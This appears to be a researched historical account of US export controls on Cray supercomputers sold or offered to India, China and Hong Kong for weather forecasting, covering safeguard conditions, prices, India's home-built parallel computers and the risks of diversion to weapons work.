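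*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, covered Cray's return to the Indian market. Another Indian article, *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997), reported on the competition to replace the X-MP/14.

| Account | Written | Conditions reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | December 1986, from talk about a secret draft | No American operators and no surprise inspections |
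| Martin and Raghuram | October 1996 | "Strict conditions", direct US security until 1994, and no use for space or nuclear research |
| Ahmed | January 1997 | Maintenance by Cray under the agreement between the two countries |
| Shukla, in Modi and ThePrint | Memoir and talk, more than 35 years after the installation | High fences, guards with rifles, and a machine room open only to Cray employees and American citizens |

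Shukla's account is the most detailed and the only one from a participant. Shukla remembers that the Americans required India to provide the fences and guards. Nobody of Indian origin except Shukla could go near the computer. Shukla, who was not an American citizen but had worked with NASA, acted as an intermediary between the American staff and the Indian weather researchers. Shukla called the conditions humiliating, and may have remembered them as harsher than they were, but is unlikely to have invented a rule that excluded every colleague.

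Under the rule, Indian meteorologists could still use the Cray from terminals elsewhere in the building, without entering the machine room. The 1996 list of conditions also limited hardware access to the few people needed to run and maintain the machine. In Shukla's account, that access depended on nationality as well as job.

Shukla's account is harder to reconcile with the 1986 report that Washington had given up its demand for American operators. If no Indian could enter the room, foreigners must have been operating the machine in practice, since someone had to start it, load its tapes and deal with breakdowns. The newspaper may have been wrong, since it was reporting what people believed about a secret document. Or the Americans may have won the demand back in the ten months before the final agreements, as a concession to the officials who opposed the sale.

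A likelier explanation is that India objected to operators who answered to the American government but accepted employees of the manufacturer. Cray had to send engineers anyway, because nobody in India could maintain the machine, and the maintenance agreement of May 1988 gave them an ordinary commercial reason to be there. They could keep Indians out of the machine room as effectively as American officials could, and Gandhi's government could describe them as part of the service. This would not explain why, according to Shukla, American citizens who did not work for Cray could also go in.

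Martin and Raghuram do not explain the phrase "direct US security", which may refer to the same Cray employees. It could also mean American guards, but Shukla does not give the guards' nationality, and India would probably not have let armed foreigners protect a government building after objecting to foreign inspectors.

None of the four accounts describes an inspection. India may have avoided inspections altogether, or it may have accepted announced visits instead of surprise ones. Announced visits are a weaker check, but Cray's employees were on site all the time and would have noticed more than a visitor could.

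The best-supported condition is the restriction on what the computer could be used for. India had told the United States that it was for monsoon and agricultural research, and Martin and Raghuram report that the Americans blocked its use for space and nuclear work. They say this led a nuclear research centre and a defence research group to build their own computers. The Times of India reported in 1992 that aeronautical engineers had been refused use of the Cray, including some working on the Light Combat Aircraft, which Reagan had offered to help with.

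American security for the Cray ended in 1994, which fits the Commerce Department's rule change that February. The change ended the special licence conditions on machines as slow as the X-MP/14 in eligible countries. If India was eligible, the conditions on its Cray would have lapsed without negotiation.

Ahmed's article, however, calls the computer in Delhi an XMP-216, which in Cray's naming system would mean two processors and 16 million words of memory. The centre's own history does not mention an upgrade, and the article may have the name wrong. If it is right, India had by then obtained the second processor that Washington refused in 1987, and four times the memory. At the same clock speed, the larger machine would have rated about 380 to 680 Mtops, depending on which units could run at once. It might then have remained above the stricter of the new limits, 500 Mtops, in which case American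 security would have ended for some other reason, perhaps a decision by the two governments.

Cray was still maintaining the machine in January 1997 under the original deal, for which the centre paid 25 million rupees a year.

### The price

Published figures for the purchase range from about $10 million to $20 million. Shukla gives the lowest figure, which he says was the full list price and far too much for a "very ordinary computer". The Christian Science Monitor gave $15 million in December 1986, and the Los Angeles Times gave $20 million in October 1987. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) put the cost at 200 million rupees, about $14 million at the 1988 exchange rate. It also dates the purchase to "about 15 years ago", ten years too early, so its figure deserves little trust.

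Both American newspaper figures predate India's contract. The $15 million reported in December 1986 was at best an estimate for a different machine, because the two sides had not yet agreed on a model and India still hoped for an X-MP/24. By October 1987 they had agreed on the smaller X-MP/14, but the reported price had risen to $20 million. That figure probably covered more than the computer, since a working centre also needed disks, software, smaller computers to handle its data and years of maintenance. India signed a separate agreement for software and maintenance.

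Ten million dollars is a plausible price for the hardware alone, since Auerbach gives the same figure for the Cray intended for Bangalore and for a basic Cray model. Maintenance could account for much of the difference. At the 1997 rate, eight years of maintenance would have cost 200 million rupees, as much as Down To Earth's figure for the computer. By 1997, Cray was arguing that a replacement would cost slightly less than a couple of years' maintenance on the old machine.

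### What the computer did for forecasting

Before the Cray, the India Meteorological Department used an IBM 360/44 installed in 1973. According to AIDMI, an Indian disaster-mitigation institute, this computer ran a barotropic model, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer. The model forecast air flow about five and a half kilometres up, one or two days ahead. Forecasters could use the result to estimate where a monsoon depression would move, but a one-layer model cannot simulate moist air rising and producing rain.

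At the discussion in Delhi, Ahluwalia recalled that scientists who used another method, regression, had given a presentation to Gandhi. They fitted a formula to past records of a few variables and used it to make predictions. Ahluwalia suspected at the time that the relationships in the formula were only statistical associations.

Forecasting a week ahead requires a model of the whole globe, because weather from far away reaches India within a few days. The model also has to finish in time to be useful. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days would have passed. Even if the five-hour estimate was for a two-processor machine, a ten-hour run on the single-processor X-MP/14 would still have left more than nine days' notice.

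The centre's main model in the 1990s was the T80. NCMRWF slides describe it as a global model with 18 layers and a resolution of about 150 kilometres. It represented conditions around the globe as a sum of waves, and the 80 in its name is the number of waves it used. At that resolution it could follow a monsoon depression, which is hundreds of kilometres across, but not an individual thunderstorm.

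Staff fed the model observations from around the world, received through the World Meteorological Organization's network. According to NCMRWF, the centre then sent advice to farmers through field units, each responsible for a zone where the climate and crops were similar. Agronomists from state universities helped turn forecasts of rain or wind into farming advice.

Rao, Saseendran and colleagues (1996), in *Medium range weather forecasts in India during Monsoon 1994*, checked how well this worked. During the main growing season of 1994, forecasters used the T80's output to forecast the weather at 20 locations one, two and three days ahead. They adjusted the output using statistics and their own reading of the weather maps.

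Forecasts of whether it would rain at a given place were right 70% of the time. Forecasts of maximum temperature at 10 locations, and of minimum temperature at 18, were accurate to about 2°C. The amount of rain was much harder to predict. The root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 17 millimetres, and Rao and colleagues wrote that this needed improvement.

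Rao and colleagues found considerable skill compared with random forecasts, but random forecasts are easy to beat. In a wet district at the height of the monsoon, a forecaster who predicted rain every day would be right most of the time. The scores for single locations covered only the first three days, while India had bought the computer for forecasts of up to ten days. For longer periods, the forecasters produced weekly rainfall forecasts for 35 regions. Because people adjusted the forecasts, we also can't tell from these scores how much of the accuracy came from the computer.

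Even so, India had gone from a one-layer model that could not forecast rain to daily rain forecasts for named places. It could not have run a global model on the old IBM. The centre's next big increase in computing power came in 2001 with a Cray SV1, whose speed of 28.8 billion operations per second was about 120 times the X-MP/14's peak. In 2003 the centre was still using the T80 for its operational global forecasts.

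## Why did India's second Cray purchase fail, and what did India build instead?

In about 1990 Cray built a $10 million X-MP, serial number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The institute had a new supercomputer centre, which its *Condolence note on the passing of Prof Vaidyeswaran Rajaraman* describes as a gift from the Indian government for the institute's 75th anniversary. The computer never left Wisconsin. In March 1993 Auerbach reported that it was on Cray's factory floor without its outer skin, and that staff used its insides to test replacement parts for other machines.

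### Two years of argument over safeguards

In April 1990, Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project, argued in The Washington Post against selling supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. He reported that Commerce and State were pushing the sales, and that even the Pentagon, which had vetoed every one under Reagan, now favoured them. Only the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with help from the Energy Department, was resisting. A longer version of the article, published that winter in Wisconsin Academy Review as *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), again lists the Pentagon among the opponents. Either the department changed its position within the year or its officials disagreed with one another.

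On 13 December 1990 President Bush ruled on long-pending applications to export computers to India, Brazil and China. The White House (1990) announced that he had approved several with "stringent safeguards", but did not name the buyers. The Bangalore computer was probably among those approved, because Auerbach describes a two-year dispute over its safeguards that ended when India withdrew in December 1992. (Johnston dates the collapse to 1993, when it became public.) If so, Bush had accepted the sale in principle, and it failed over the conditions.

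The US government wanted Cray representatives at the institute in Bangalore to make sure that nobody used the computer for weapons work, and the Indian government balked, according to a trade newsletter report that Halan (1993) posted online in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*. India had tolerated Cray employees at the weather centre in Delhi, who maintained the computer there, but the declared purpose of those in Bangalore would have been to monitor Indian scientists' calculations.

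India also had less reason to concede than in 1987. By late 1992 it had a parallel computer of its own, and the Cray on offer was a ten-year-old design. Cray could not find another customer for number 1205, because anyone with $10 million could buy one of its newer models. The sale failed while officials were still holding up the licence, so they never had to refuse it.

Ahmed and Mazumdar give a different explanation in *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors*, a later Indian newspaper article from February 1998. They write that Cray abandoned the sale because the United States set a ceiling of 900 Mtops in 1991 and withdrew it in 1993. But the 1991 threshold was 195 Mtops, and it triggered safeguards, not a ban. Auerbach's account, written within months of the sale's collapse, is more reliable.

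A former student recalls in *Cray RPi*, a personal web page, that the institute spent the money on more than 100 workstations, which gave many more people access to a computer. The page gets the Cray model's name wrong, so it is weak evidence for the details.

### Why was a research institute harder to safeguard than a weather centre?

Milhollin's winter article calls the computer in Delhi a "single-user, single-use" machine. It ran one forecasting program on one kind of data. An auditor could notice a second program, or input that had not come from a weather station, without understanding meteorology.

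The Bangalore computer would have served the whole faculty. Some members studied stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and one project modelled the performance of solid rocket fuel. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), an opinion article that the Wisconsin Project republished, adds that the British government later put the institute on its list of organisations that bought technology for India's missile programmes.

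Milhollin's main argument was that the same equations describe airflow around the nose of an aircraft and the nose of a missile. An aeronautical engineer with permission to study wings could switch to missile fins by changing the shape in the input file. The run would take about as long as before, so the operating records that exposed an odd job on a weather computer would have shown nothing unusual. A peer review group, which the 1996 rule later required for universities, would have drawn its experts from the engineer's own faculty.

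Cray officials replied that the safeguards on number 1205, the Delhi weather centre's Cray, were sufficient. As evidence, they said the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers, some of whom needed calculations for surface-to-surface missiles. This showed that the safeguards worked in Delhi, but it is weak evidence that they would have worked in Bangalore. The weather centre could refuse the engineers because aerodynamics had nothing to do with monsoons, whereas aerodynamics would have been an approved use at an institute that taught aeronautics.

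Milhollin went too far in calling effective inspection impossible. An inspector who read the source code would have had a fair chance of spotting a nuclear weapon design, since few engineers need to know how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure. Missile work was much harder to tell apart from civilian work.

The Commerce Department soon relaxed its position and licensed two American computers for the institute, an IBM supercomputer installed in 1994 and a Digital Equipment machine installed in 1996. The IBM machine was faster than the Cray and arrived within two years of the institute losing that sale. IBM rated it at 1.4 billion operations per second. If that figure is in theoretical operations, the machine fell just below the new supercomputer threshold of 1,500 Mtops. IBM upgraded it to 5.8 billion operations per second in 1997 without a licence, and the US Customs Service opened an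 investigation the following year.

### How PARAM worked

The Indian government decided in 1987 to build a supercomputer, according to *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, the best technical account of India's own computers. Its author, L. M. Patnaik, is a professor at the institute that had ordered the Cray. In August 1988, Patnaik writes, the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build the machine. C-DAC received 375 million rupees for three years. Auerbach puts this at $10 million, "coincidentally" the price of the Cray, and Patnaik puts it at $12 million. Both figures seem to use later exchange rates, after the rupee had fallen. At the 1988 rate, the budget was about $26 million, more than two and a half times the Cray's price.

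C-DAC's engineers connected many cheap microprocessors rather than trying to copy a vector processor. Each microprocessor had its own memory and exchanged data with the others by sending messages. PARAM 8000 used up to 256 transputers, chips from the British company Inmos with built-in links to one another. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full version in August 1991, on time and within budget.

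The transputers soon proved too slow. In its next model, PARAM 8600, C-DAC gave each node an Intel i860 as its main processor and kept four transputers to handle messages. Programs written for the old model still ran on the new one. The two models together took more than 300 person-years and over a million lines of code. Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported", but those chips did all the arithmetic. The later PARAM 9000 used processors from Sun, according to C-DAC.

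India was openly getting around the threshold with small, commercially available parts, as Gordon Bell had warned a buyer could. To stop this, the US government would have had to restrict the chips, which their makers sold worldwide for use in ordinary products.

### Flosolver and ANUPAM

India had built a parallel computer, Flosolver, before PARAM. The National Aerospace Laboratories (NAL) in Bangalore began the project in 1986 because its old UNIVAC could not handle airflow calculations, and had a version with four Intel processors working the same year. A later version, the Mk3, had eight i860 processors and a sustained speed of just over 15 Mflops. NAL's scientists could use it to calculate the aerodynamic forces on an entire aircraft, divided into 6,000 panels, in less than an hour.

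Scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Bombay, the centre of India's nuclear research, built ANUPAM. Until 1992 they depended on outdated Norsk Data computers that took hours to solve moderate problems. They estimated they needed a sustained 200 Mflops. They discussed buying a machine from C-DAC, but decided to build their own because of what Patnaik calls the "vulnerability" of the programme. They assembled ANUPAM from standard i860 boards supplied by the Indian company Wipro, starting with eight processors and later expanding to 32.

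A defence laboratory, ANURAG, built a computer called PACE for aircraft design, and a telecommunications centre built one called CHIPPS. The speeds below are in Mflops and come from Patnaik, but the peaks for PARAM and ANUPAM are calculated by multiplying the number of main processors by the peak he gives for each processor.

| Computer | Main processors | Peak | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 | 256 transputers | 1,088 | 100–200 in applications |
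| PARAM 8600 | 16 Intel i860s | 960 | 100–200 in applications |
| ANUPAM | 8 Intel i860s | 800 | 52 on the Linpack benchmark, 106 multiplying matrices |
| ANUPAM | 24 Intel i860s | 2,400 | Over 160 on airflow into an engine intake |
| PACE | 128 Motorola 68030s | Not given | Over 30 on large problems |

PARAM and ANUPAM ran at about 6% to 21% of their peak speeds. The peaks themselves are uncertain, because Patnaik lists the i860 processor's peak as 60 Mflops in PARAM and 100 in ANUPAM. Much of the loss came from communication between processors. In ANUPAM, for example, eight processors shared a single channel that carried at most 40 megabytes a second, so they often had to wait for one another's results.

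### Was PARAM 28 times as powerful as the Cray?

Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, but did not explain the figure. It is almost certainly a ratio of peak speeds. The newsletter that Halan posted gives a peak of 6 gigaflops (6,000 Mflops) for the largest PARAM 8600. A one-processor X-MP with a 9.5-nanosecond cycle can finish one addition and one multiplication per cycle, which gives a peak of about 210 Mflops. The PARAM's peak is about 28.5 times higher.

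The ratio is much smaller for sustained speeds. The newsletter describes the largest model as having 256 parallel and 64 sequential processors, which fits 64 i860s with four transputers each. Sixteen nodes sustained 100 to 200 Mflops, so 64 could have sustained 400 to 800 if communication did not reduce the gain from adding nodes. That is two to four times the Cray's peak. The Cray also ran below its peak, and if it sustained half, PARAM was four to eight times as fast. This was still impressive for a first attempt, but PARAM could reach such speeds only on programs that divided neatly among 64 processors.

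Later retellings sometimes apply the claim to PARAM 8000. Its peak speed was about five times the Cray's, and its sustained speed at best roughly matched the Cray's peak.

On 23 November 1992, a few weeks before India gave up on the Bangalore Cray, the Department of Science and Technology held a meeting on computers for the weather centre. It then invited the makers of Indian parallel computers to test their machines by running the centre's T80 forecasting model from identical starting conditions (Sinha and Nanjundiah, *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction*, 1998). The T80 was a hard test for parallel computers because it used waves that spanned the globe, so each processor needed data from many others at every time step.

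The early results were modest. In June 1994 Down To Earth reported that a Flosolver with four processors had run the 50,000-line program more slowly than the old Cray. U. N. Sinha, who led the Flosolver team, expected an eight-processor version to match the Cray at 5 million rupees, a fortieth of the Cray's reported price. Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped adapt the program for PARAM, told Martin and Raghuram in 1996 that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, answered that PARAM had met the benchmarks with a program written for a Cray. By then Bhasin had left C-DAC for the company that owned Cray, so both men had a commercial interest in the dispute.

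C-DAC's 1998 model, PARAM 10000, had a peak speed of 100 gigaflops, according to Frontline's *Towards teraflops*. That is well over 200 times the peak of even a two-processor X-MP. Outlook India's *Param Aur Hum* reports that it ran a ten-day weather forecast in 4 minutes 50 seconds, against 15 minutes on the Cray, which makes it only about three times as fast on that program. The article does not say how many of the PARAM's processors were used. Fifteen minutes seems too short for a ten-day forecast on an X-MP, but the ratio holds if both computers ran the same job.

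P. S. Dhekne, the head of BARC's computer division, told a workshop in June 2005 that ANUPAM had replaced the weather centre's Cray and produced operational forecasts for five years. In his abstract in *High Performance Computing for Weather Prediction*, he identifies the old machine as an XMP216, which supports the 1997 report that the Delhi Cray had gained a second processor. India had therefore replaced its first Cray with an Indian-built computer by about 2000, although the centre bought a new Cray the following year.

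### Did the delay create a competitor?

Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office told Auerbach that the government had "essentially created competition for Cray and other U.S. computer makers". She asked why an Indian buyer would now choose a Cray over a cheaper machine that did not require hard currency. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for both American business and non-proliferation. India could use its own computers in its nuclear programme without restriction, and could sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

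A typical PARAM cost $350,000, and by October 1993 C-DAC had sold 20 in India and four abroad, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). The foreign buyers were a Canadian university, a German university and a Russian design institute, which bought two. Three years later, Martin and Raghuram counted 30 sales, still only four of them abroad. At $350,000 each, 30 PARAMs would have brought in about $10.5 million, roughly the price of the Cray that India did not buy and less than half of C-DAC's first budget.

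Kjaer was right that Cray lost business in India, but the wider claim does not fit the evidence well. In 1998 Ahmed and Mazumdar found that Silicon Graphics (Cray's owner), IBM and Digital dominated the Indian market for high-end systems, with more than 500 installations. Even BARC planned to buy a Cray in 1996. H. K. Kaura, then head of its computer division, said it needed one for high-speed jobs because its own machines would have had to be modified. Bhasin compared a Cray and a PARAM to "a product and a prototype".

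Milhollin drew the opposite lesson from the collapse of the sale. He said the fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy" of making a Cray hard to get, and that someone's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. The extra work PARAM required supports his view, since buyers had to rewrite every program for many processors, and weapons designers would have had to do the same.

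But that comparison overstates the Cray's advantage for weapons work. On the airflow program, a 24-processor ANUPAM sustained more than 160 Mflops, at least three-quarters of the peak speed of a one-processor X-MP. It stood inside BARC, India's main nuclear laboratory, with no American inspectors or usage logs. BARC would never have been an approved user of the Bangalore institute's Cray, so the refusal did not cause this situation, and approving the sale would not have let Washington monitor ANUPAM. The refusal kept one more supercomputer away from the institute's rocket researchers for a year or two, until the Commerce Department licensed the IBM.

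### Would India have built these computers anyway?

India's PARAM project began before the Bangalore Cray sale collapsed, so the collapse cannot have prompted it. Prime Minister Gandhi asked for a parallel-processing project in 1986–87, according to Business Standard. C-DAC opened in 1988 and delivered PARAM 8000 sixteen months before India withdrew from the sale.

The Bangalore affair came too late to have started India's own supercomputer projects. The delays over the weather computer are a more likely cause, and BARC's worry about its vulnerability also suggests this. Patnaik also credits a "firm belief" that India could develop the technology itself. The controls probably still made Indian ministers more willing to fund the work.

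Flosolver suggests that India would have built parallel computers even without the Cray dispute. NAL began it before the Cray talks had ended, for its own scientific needs and under the influence of similar projects abroad. Engineers in many countries were then joining cheap microprocessors together, and Indian engineers would have done so too, though they might have had much less money. NAL's former director, R. Narasimha, complained that the laboratory could not get funds earlier to make Flosolver the country's first parallel supercomputer.

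The idea that denial strengthens its target is still current. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper from an Indian think tank, Goswami (2026) argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. Goswami uses supercomputing as an example, but says that the American restrictions began after India's nuclear tests of 1998 and that India's response began with a national programme in 2015. In fact, C-DAC had been building supercomputers for ten years by 1998. Goswami also concedes that India still has a long way to go, with about half the content of its recent machines made at home.

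*India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* (Feldman, 2018) reported in January 2018 that India's two fastest supercomputers were Crays. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had also bought a Cray, according to Amritt's *Indian Institute of Science Installs Cray Petaflop Supercomputer*.

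## What was licensed to China and Hong Kong for weather forecasting?

China had been testing nuclear weapons since 1964, so its weapons designers stood to gain more from a supercomputer than India's did. COCOM's embargo also covered China, yet the Commerce Department approved thousands of computer licences for the country, and in November 1993 President Clinton allowed China's weather service to buy a Cray.

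### Computers for China under COCOM

The Soviet Union had once bought large American computers too. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Ford administration let Control Data sell some Cyber 17x machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and approved computers for Soviet air traffic control and the Kama River truck plant. Carter and Reagan then tightened the rules and cancelled several large sales in response to the invasion of Afghanistan and Soviet human rights policies.

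China's access improved in the same years. China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, and for most of the 1980s the United States treated China as a counterweight. Exports to China had their own performance limits, and a Bureau of Export Administration rule on Hong Kong mentions separate advisory notes for China and for other controlled countries. COCOM still restricted exports to China, but officials could approve them much more often.

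The Wisconsin Project's *Dual-Use American Equipment Licensed for Export to China 1988–1998* (2017) gives yearly totals from Commerce Department records. Figures for 1995 were unavailable.

| Fiscal year | Computer licences approved | Value ($ million) | Average per licence ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2,721 | 1,503 | 0.55 |
| 1989 | 2,684 | 1,612 | 0.60 |
| 1990 | 2,055 | 1,604 | 0.78 |
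| 1991 | 1,212 | 819 | 0.68 |
| 1992 | 845 | 656 | 0.78 |
| 1993 | 924 | 620 | 0.67 |
| 1994 | 617 | 926 | 1.50 |
| 1996 | 20 | 39 | 1.97 |
| 1997 | 16 | 8 | 0.52 |

The Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989 had little immediate effect on these totals. In fiscal 1990, which began four months later, officials approved almost as much by value as the year before. Approvals fell sharply in fiscal 1991, after COCOM had begun to reform its computer controls, so part of the drop probably reflects sales that no longer needed a licence.

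Most of the licensed computers were modest, since the average licence was worth far less than a supercomputer. According to the Wisconsin Project, the United States effectively denied China high-performance computers until 1993. The average licence value jumped to $1.5 million in fiscal 1994, which fits this account, although it would also have risen if fewer small machines needed licences.

Because the totals are by type of equipment, they do not show how many computers went to weather, earthquake or oil users.

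Tech Monitor reported that the Chinese State Education Commission and the World Bank had chosen a Cray subsidiary to supply three S-MP machines to three Chinese universities. These were "minisupercomputers" with Sparc microprocessors, much smaller than the vector machines that made Cray famous. Cray would not disclose the price. It planned to open an office in Beijing.

### The $8 million Cray

In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for selling M-11 missile parts and technology to Pakistan. The dispute also held up the sale of an $8 million supercomputer. *US lifts ban on sale of computer* (Whitaker, 1993) reported that Washington allowed the sale as a gesture just before Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle on 19 November. Their meeting was the first US-China summit since Tiananmen.

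The computer was one of several concessions. American officials said they would lift a ban on components for Chinese nuclear power plants. Secretary of State Warren Christopher reportedly offered to exempt two satellites from the sanctions if China agreed to talks on its missile sales. But the sanctions stayed in place after the summit, the South China Morning Post reported.

Whitaker did not name the maker or the buyer. Clinton said the computer was for China's weather service, and *Russia, China, and Supercomputers*, a Stanford University student project, identifies it as a Cray. Nine months later, CIA analysts considered the possible misuse of a Cray at the National Meteorological Center in Beijing, so the center was probably the user.

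Clinton had earlier accused the Bush administration of coddling China, and reporters in Seattle asked him to explain the sale. In *Exchange With Reporters Prior to Discussions With Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1993), he said that his policy had not changed and that China could get such a computer elsewhere. He also called the sale a sign that the United States would work with China if China reciprocated on human rights, proliferation and trade.

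Clinton's claim that China could buy elsewhere was weak in November 1993, because the United States could still veto a Japanese sale to China through COCOM. His argument became much stronger when COCOM ended four months later, since Japan would then have had to consult Washington at most.

The diplomatic reason explains the timing better. In 1993 Clinton renewed China's normal trading privileges but made the next year's renewal depend on progress in human rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Relations*. He needed something to offer in the meantime, and a weather computer was easier to defend than a satellite. The sale was also small, at less than 1% of the value of computers licensed to China in fiscal 1994. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'New Beginning' With US* reported that Chinese analysts thought the approval could open the way to more technology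 transfers.

Neither Clinton nor Whitaker named the model or stated the conditions of the licence. The price suggests one of Cray's smaller machines. If the machine reached the 195 Mtops threshold, the 1991 accord with Japan required strict safeguards. Under the regulations as of January 1995, the United States would generally refuse to license supercomputers for China and would attach safeguards from the published list to any licence it did grant. The 1993 sale was probably such an exception.

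It is also unclear how American officials could have confirmed that the weather service was using the machine as licensed. Citing sovereignty, China had long refused to let them visit exported equipment after delivery, and it did not agree to any such visits until June 1998. Unless the Cray's licence overrode that policy, US officials would have relied on the manufacturer's staff and the usage logs.

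### Nuclear researchers at the weather centre

The National Meteorological Center began using a Chinese supercomputer, the Galaxy-II, the month before Clinton approved the sale. *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994), a formerly secret paper from the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, describes the machine and some of its users.

The centre had ordered the Galaxy-II in 1988 from a military university in Changsha to forecast the weather several days ahead. The machine had four processors with a cycle time of 20 nanoseconds, slower than the 12.5 nanoseconds of a 1978 Cray-1. If each processor completed one addition and one multiplication per cycle, it would reach 100 Mflops, and all four together would reach the 400 Mflops that the Chinese claimed.

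The CIA rated the whole machine at only 400 to 500 Mtops, about the same as a scientific workstation that cost less than $100,000 in the West. Its input and output connections also appeared to be very slow. It was adequate for forecasting, but the analysts thought Chinese meteorologists would almost certainly prefer a Cray, because it would be faster, more reliable and easier to use. Most of the world's main forecasting centres had Crays, so the Chinese could also have shared programs with them. A Japanese machine was the second choice, because adapting the software would take more time and money.

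Scientists from IAPCM, an institute that worked on nuclear weapons, had also been using the Galaxy-II at the weather centre. The CIA thought they were most likely testing programs, or parts of their nuclear simulation codes, before their own Galaxy-II arrived in late 1994. American weapons designers often did the same before they received a new computer.

The less likely explanation was that the scientists were doing actual design work. The weather centre was fairly open and its computer was networked with many others, so colleagues or visiting foreigners might have noticed. But the analysts wrote that even part-time use could speed up the institute's projects, and that its designers might accept the risk of being noticed.

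China had built the Galaxy-II itself, so none of this broke an American licence, but it showed that the weather centre was willing to let weapons scientists use its computers. The CIA warned that a Cray at the same centre would be considerably more useful to them, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent such a diversion". The United States could withhold spare parts after discovering a violation, but a scientist with an account could run a job overnight and leave with the results before anyone read the log.

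The analysts discussed misuse of a Cray only as a possibility. Either the machine had not arrived by August 1994 or they had no evidence that anyone had misused it.

### The Hong Kong Observatory's Cray

The Hong Kong Observatory's Cray came later, in 1999, two years after Britain handed the territory over to China. A senior forecaster publicly described the conditions attached to it.

The Observatory chose a Cray SV1, the same model that India's weather centre bought two years later. The South China Morning Post's *Weather computer awaiting approval* gave its price as $10 million and its rating as 21,000 Mtops. Commerce had approved the export, and the application was with the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Justice and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The manufacturer expected a decision in about 30 days.

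After the machine arrived, Tech Monitor reported that the American government was requiring the Observatory to keep it behind a glazed wall, monitor it by closed-circuit television 24 hours a day, and let only a handful of officers with security clearance use it.

Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in weather forecasting, was not allowed to use the computer. "I can see it, but not touch it," he said. The Observatory had never before kept an officer of his rank from using its equipment.

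In Hong Kong, entry to the machine room depended on a clearance, so some of the Observatory's own staff could qualify. In Delhi a decade earlier, as Shukla remembered it, entry had depended on nationality.

The glass and cameras showed who went near the computer, but not what it was calculating. To monitor its calculations, the Observatory would have needed usage logs and controls on jobs sent from other terminals, and Chan did not mention either.

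Before the handover, Washington had treated Hong Kong as a trusted trading partner. The Bureau of Export Administration had promised faster decisions on licence applications for Hong Kong and had stopped requiring separate American permission for some re-exports from there to China. Hong Kong kept a different trade status from the mainland after the handover. The South China Morning Post reported that a mainland buyer would have faced a 10-day review, followed by a second round of up to three months.

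That 10-day review applied to tier 3 countries, so Hong Kong was evidently still in tier 2. Tier 2 buyers needed a licence for computers above 10,000 Mtops, and above 20,000 Mtops the United States could also require safeguards at the site. The Observatory's machine was just above 20,000 Mtops, so its size alone could have led to some conditions even if Hong Kong had still been British.

Chan thought the reason was "all political", and Tech Monitor wrote that the security was meant to stop China from using the computer for other purposes. American officials had reason to worry about Hong Kong in particular. According to the South China Morning Post, they had complained in 1997 that a Sun computer sold to a Hong Kong company had ended up at a military research institute in Changsha. A report to Congress had just alleged that China was stealing American nuclear secrets and using Hong Kong as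 a conduit.

Hong Kong's separate status therefore got the Observatory a quicker decision and a much larger computer than a mainland centre could expect. By late 1998 the most powerful machines the United States had exported to the mainland were rated at about 10,000 Mtops, half the rating of the Observatory's. The Observatory probably had to accept the strict conditions in return for that treatment.

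The Observatory was running its regional forecasting model on the new computer by the end of 1999, according to WMO's *Global Data Processing System Progress Report for 1999*. The machine had 16 processors and a peak speed of 19.2 billion operations per second. The model covered a wide area on a 60-kilometre grid and a smaller one on a 20-kilometre grid, and used rainfall measurements from radar and gauges.

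### Was weather forecasting a safe use?

India, China and Hong Kong all asked for a Cray to forecast the weather. This was the easiest civilian purpose for Washington to accept, because an unusual job stands out against a forecasting centre's fixed routine. But forecasting took at least four to six hours a day on Beijing's Galaxy-II, which left up to 18 or 20 hours for other work. A machine four times as fast would leave even more time, because it would finish the same forecasts in 60 to 90 minutes, unless the forecasters switched to a more detailed model.

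A licence could deal with this by capping the monthly processor time, as the 1996 list of conditions allowed. The cap could not be too tight, because meteorologists also need time to develop new models and rerun old cases. That work is irregular, and a false description of it would be the hardest to spot. Chan said of the Observatory's Cray that if it could model the atmosphere, "you can use it to model anything, say a nuclear bomb".

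Armed forces also benefit from weather forecasts when nobody secretly misuses the computer. Goodman and colleagues point out that weather shaped the planning of the Normandy landings and affected the start of the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. American airmen bombed Nagasaki because clouds hid their first target. Commanders need forecasts most for air operations, landings from the sea and precision weapons.

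Logs and guards could not have prevented military forecasting, because military forecasters use the same basic techniques as civilian ones. Military forecasts differ in who receives them, how detailed they are and how much depends on their accuracy. Military forecasters may also have data from special sensors, and must be able to produce a detailed forecast for any part of the world at short notice. Goodman and colleagues found no feasible way to counter an adversary's improved forecasts, so American commanders could only adjust their own plans.

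The size of the computer was the one thing a licence could limit here. Goodman and colleagues give these examples of what forecasts needed in the mid-1990s:

| Forecast | Computer needed |
|---|---|
| Global, on a 120-kilometre grid | A workstation of about 200 Mtops |
| Tactical, on a 45-kilometre grid | More than 10,000 Mtops |
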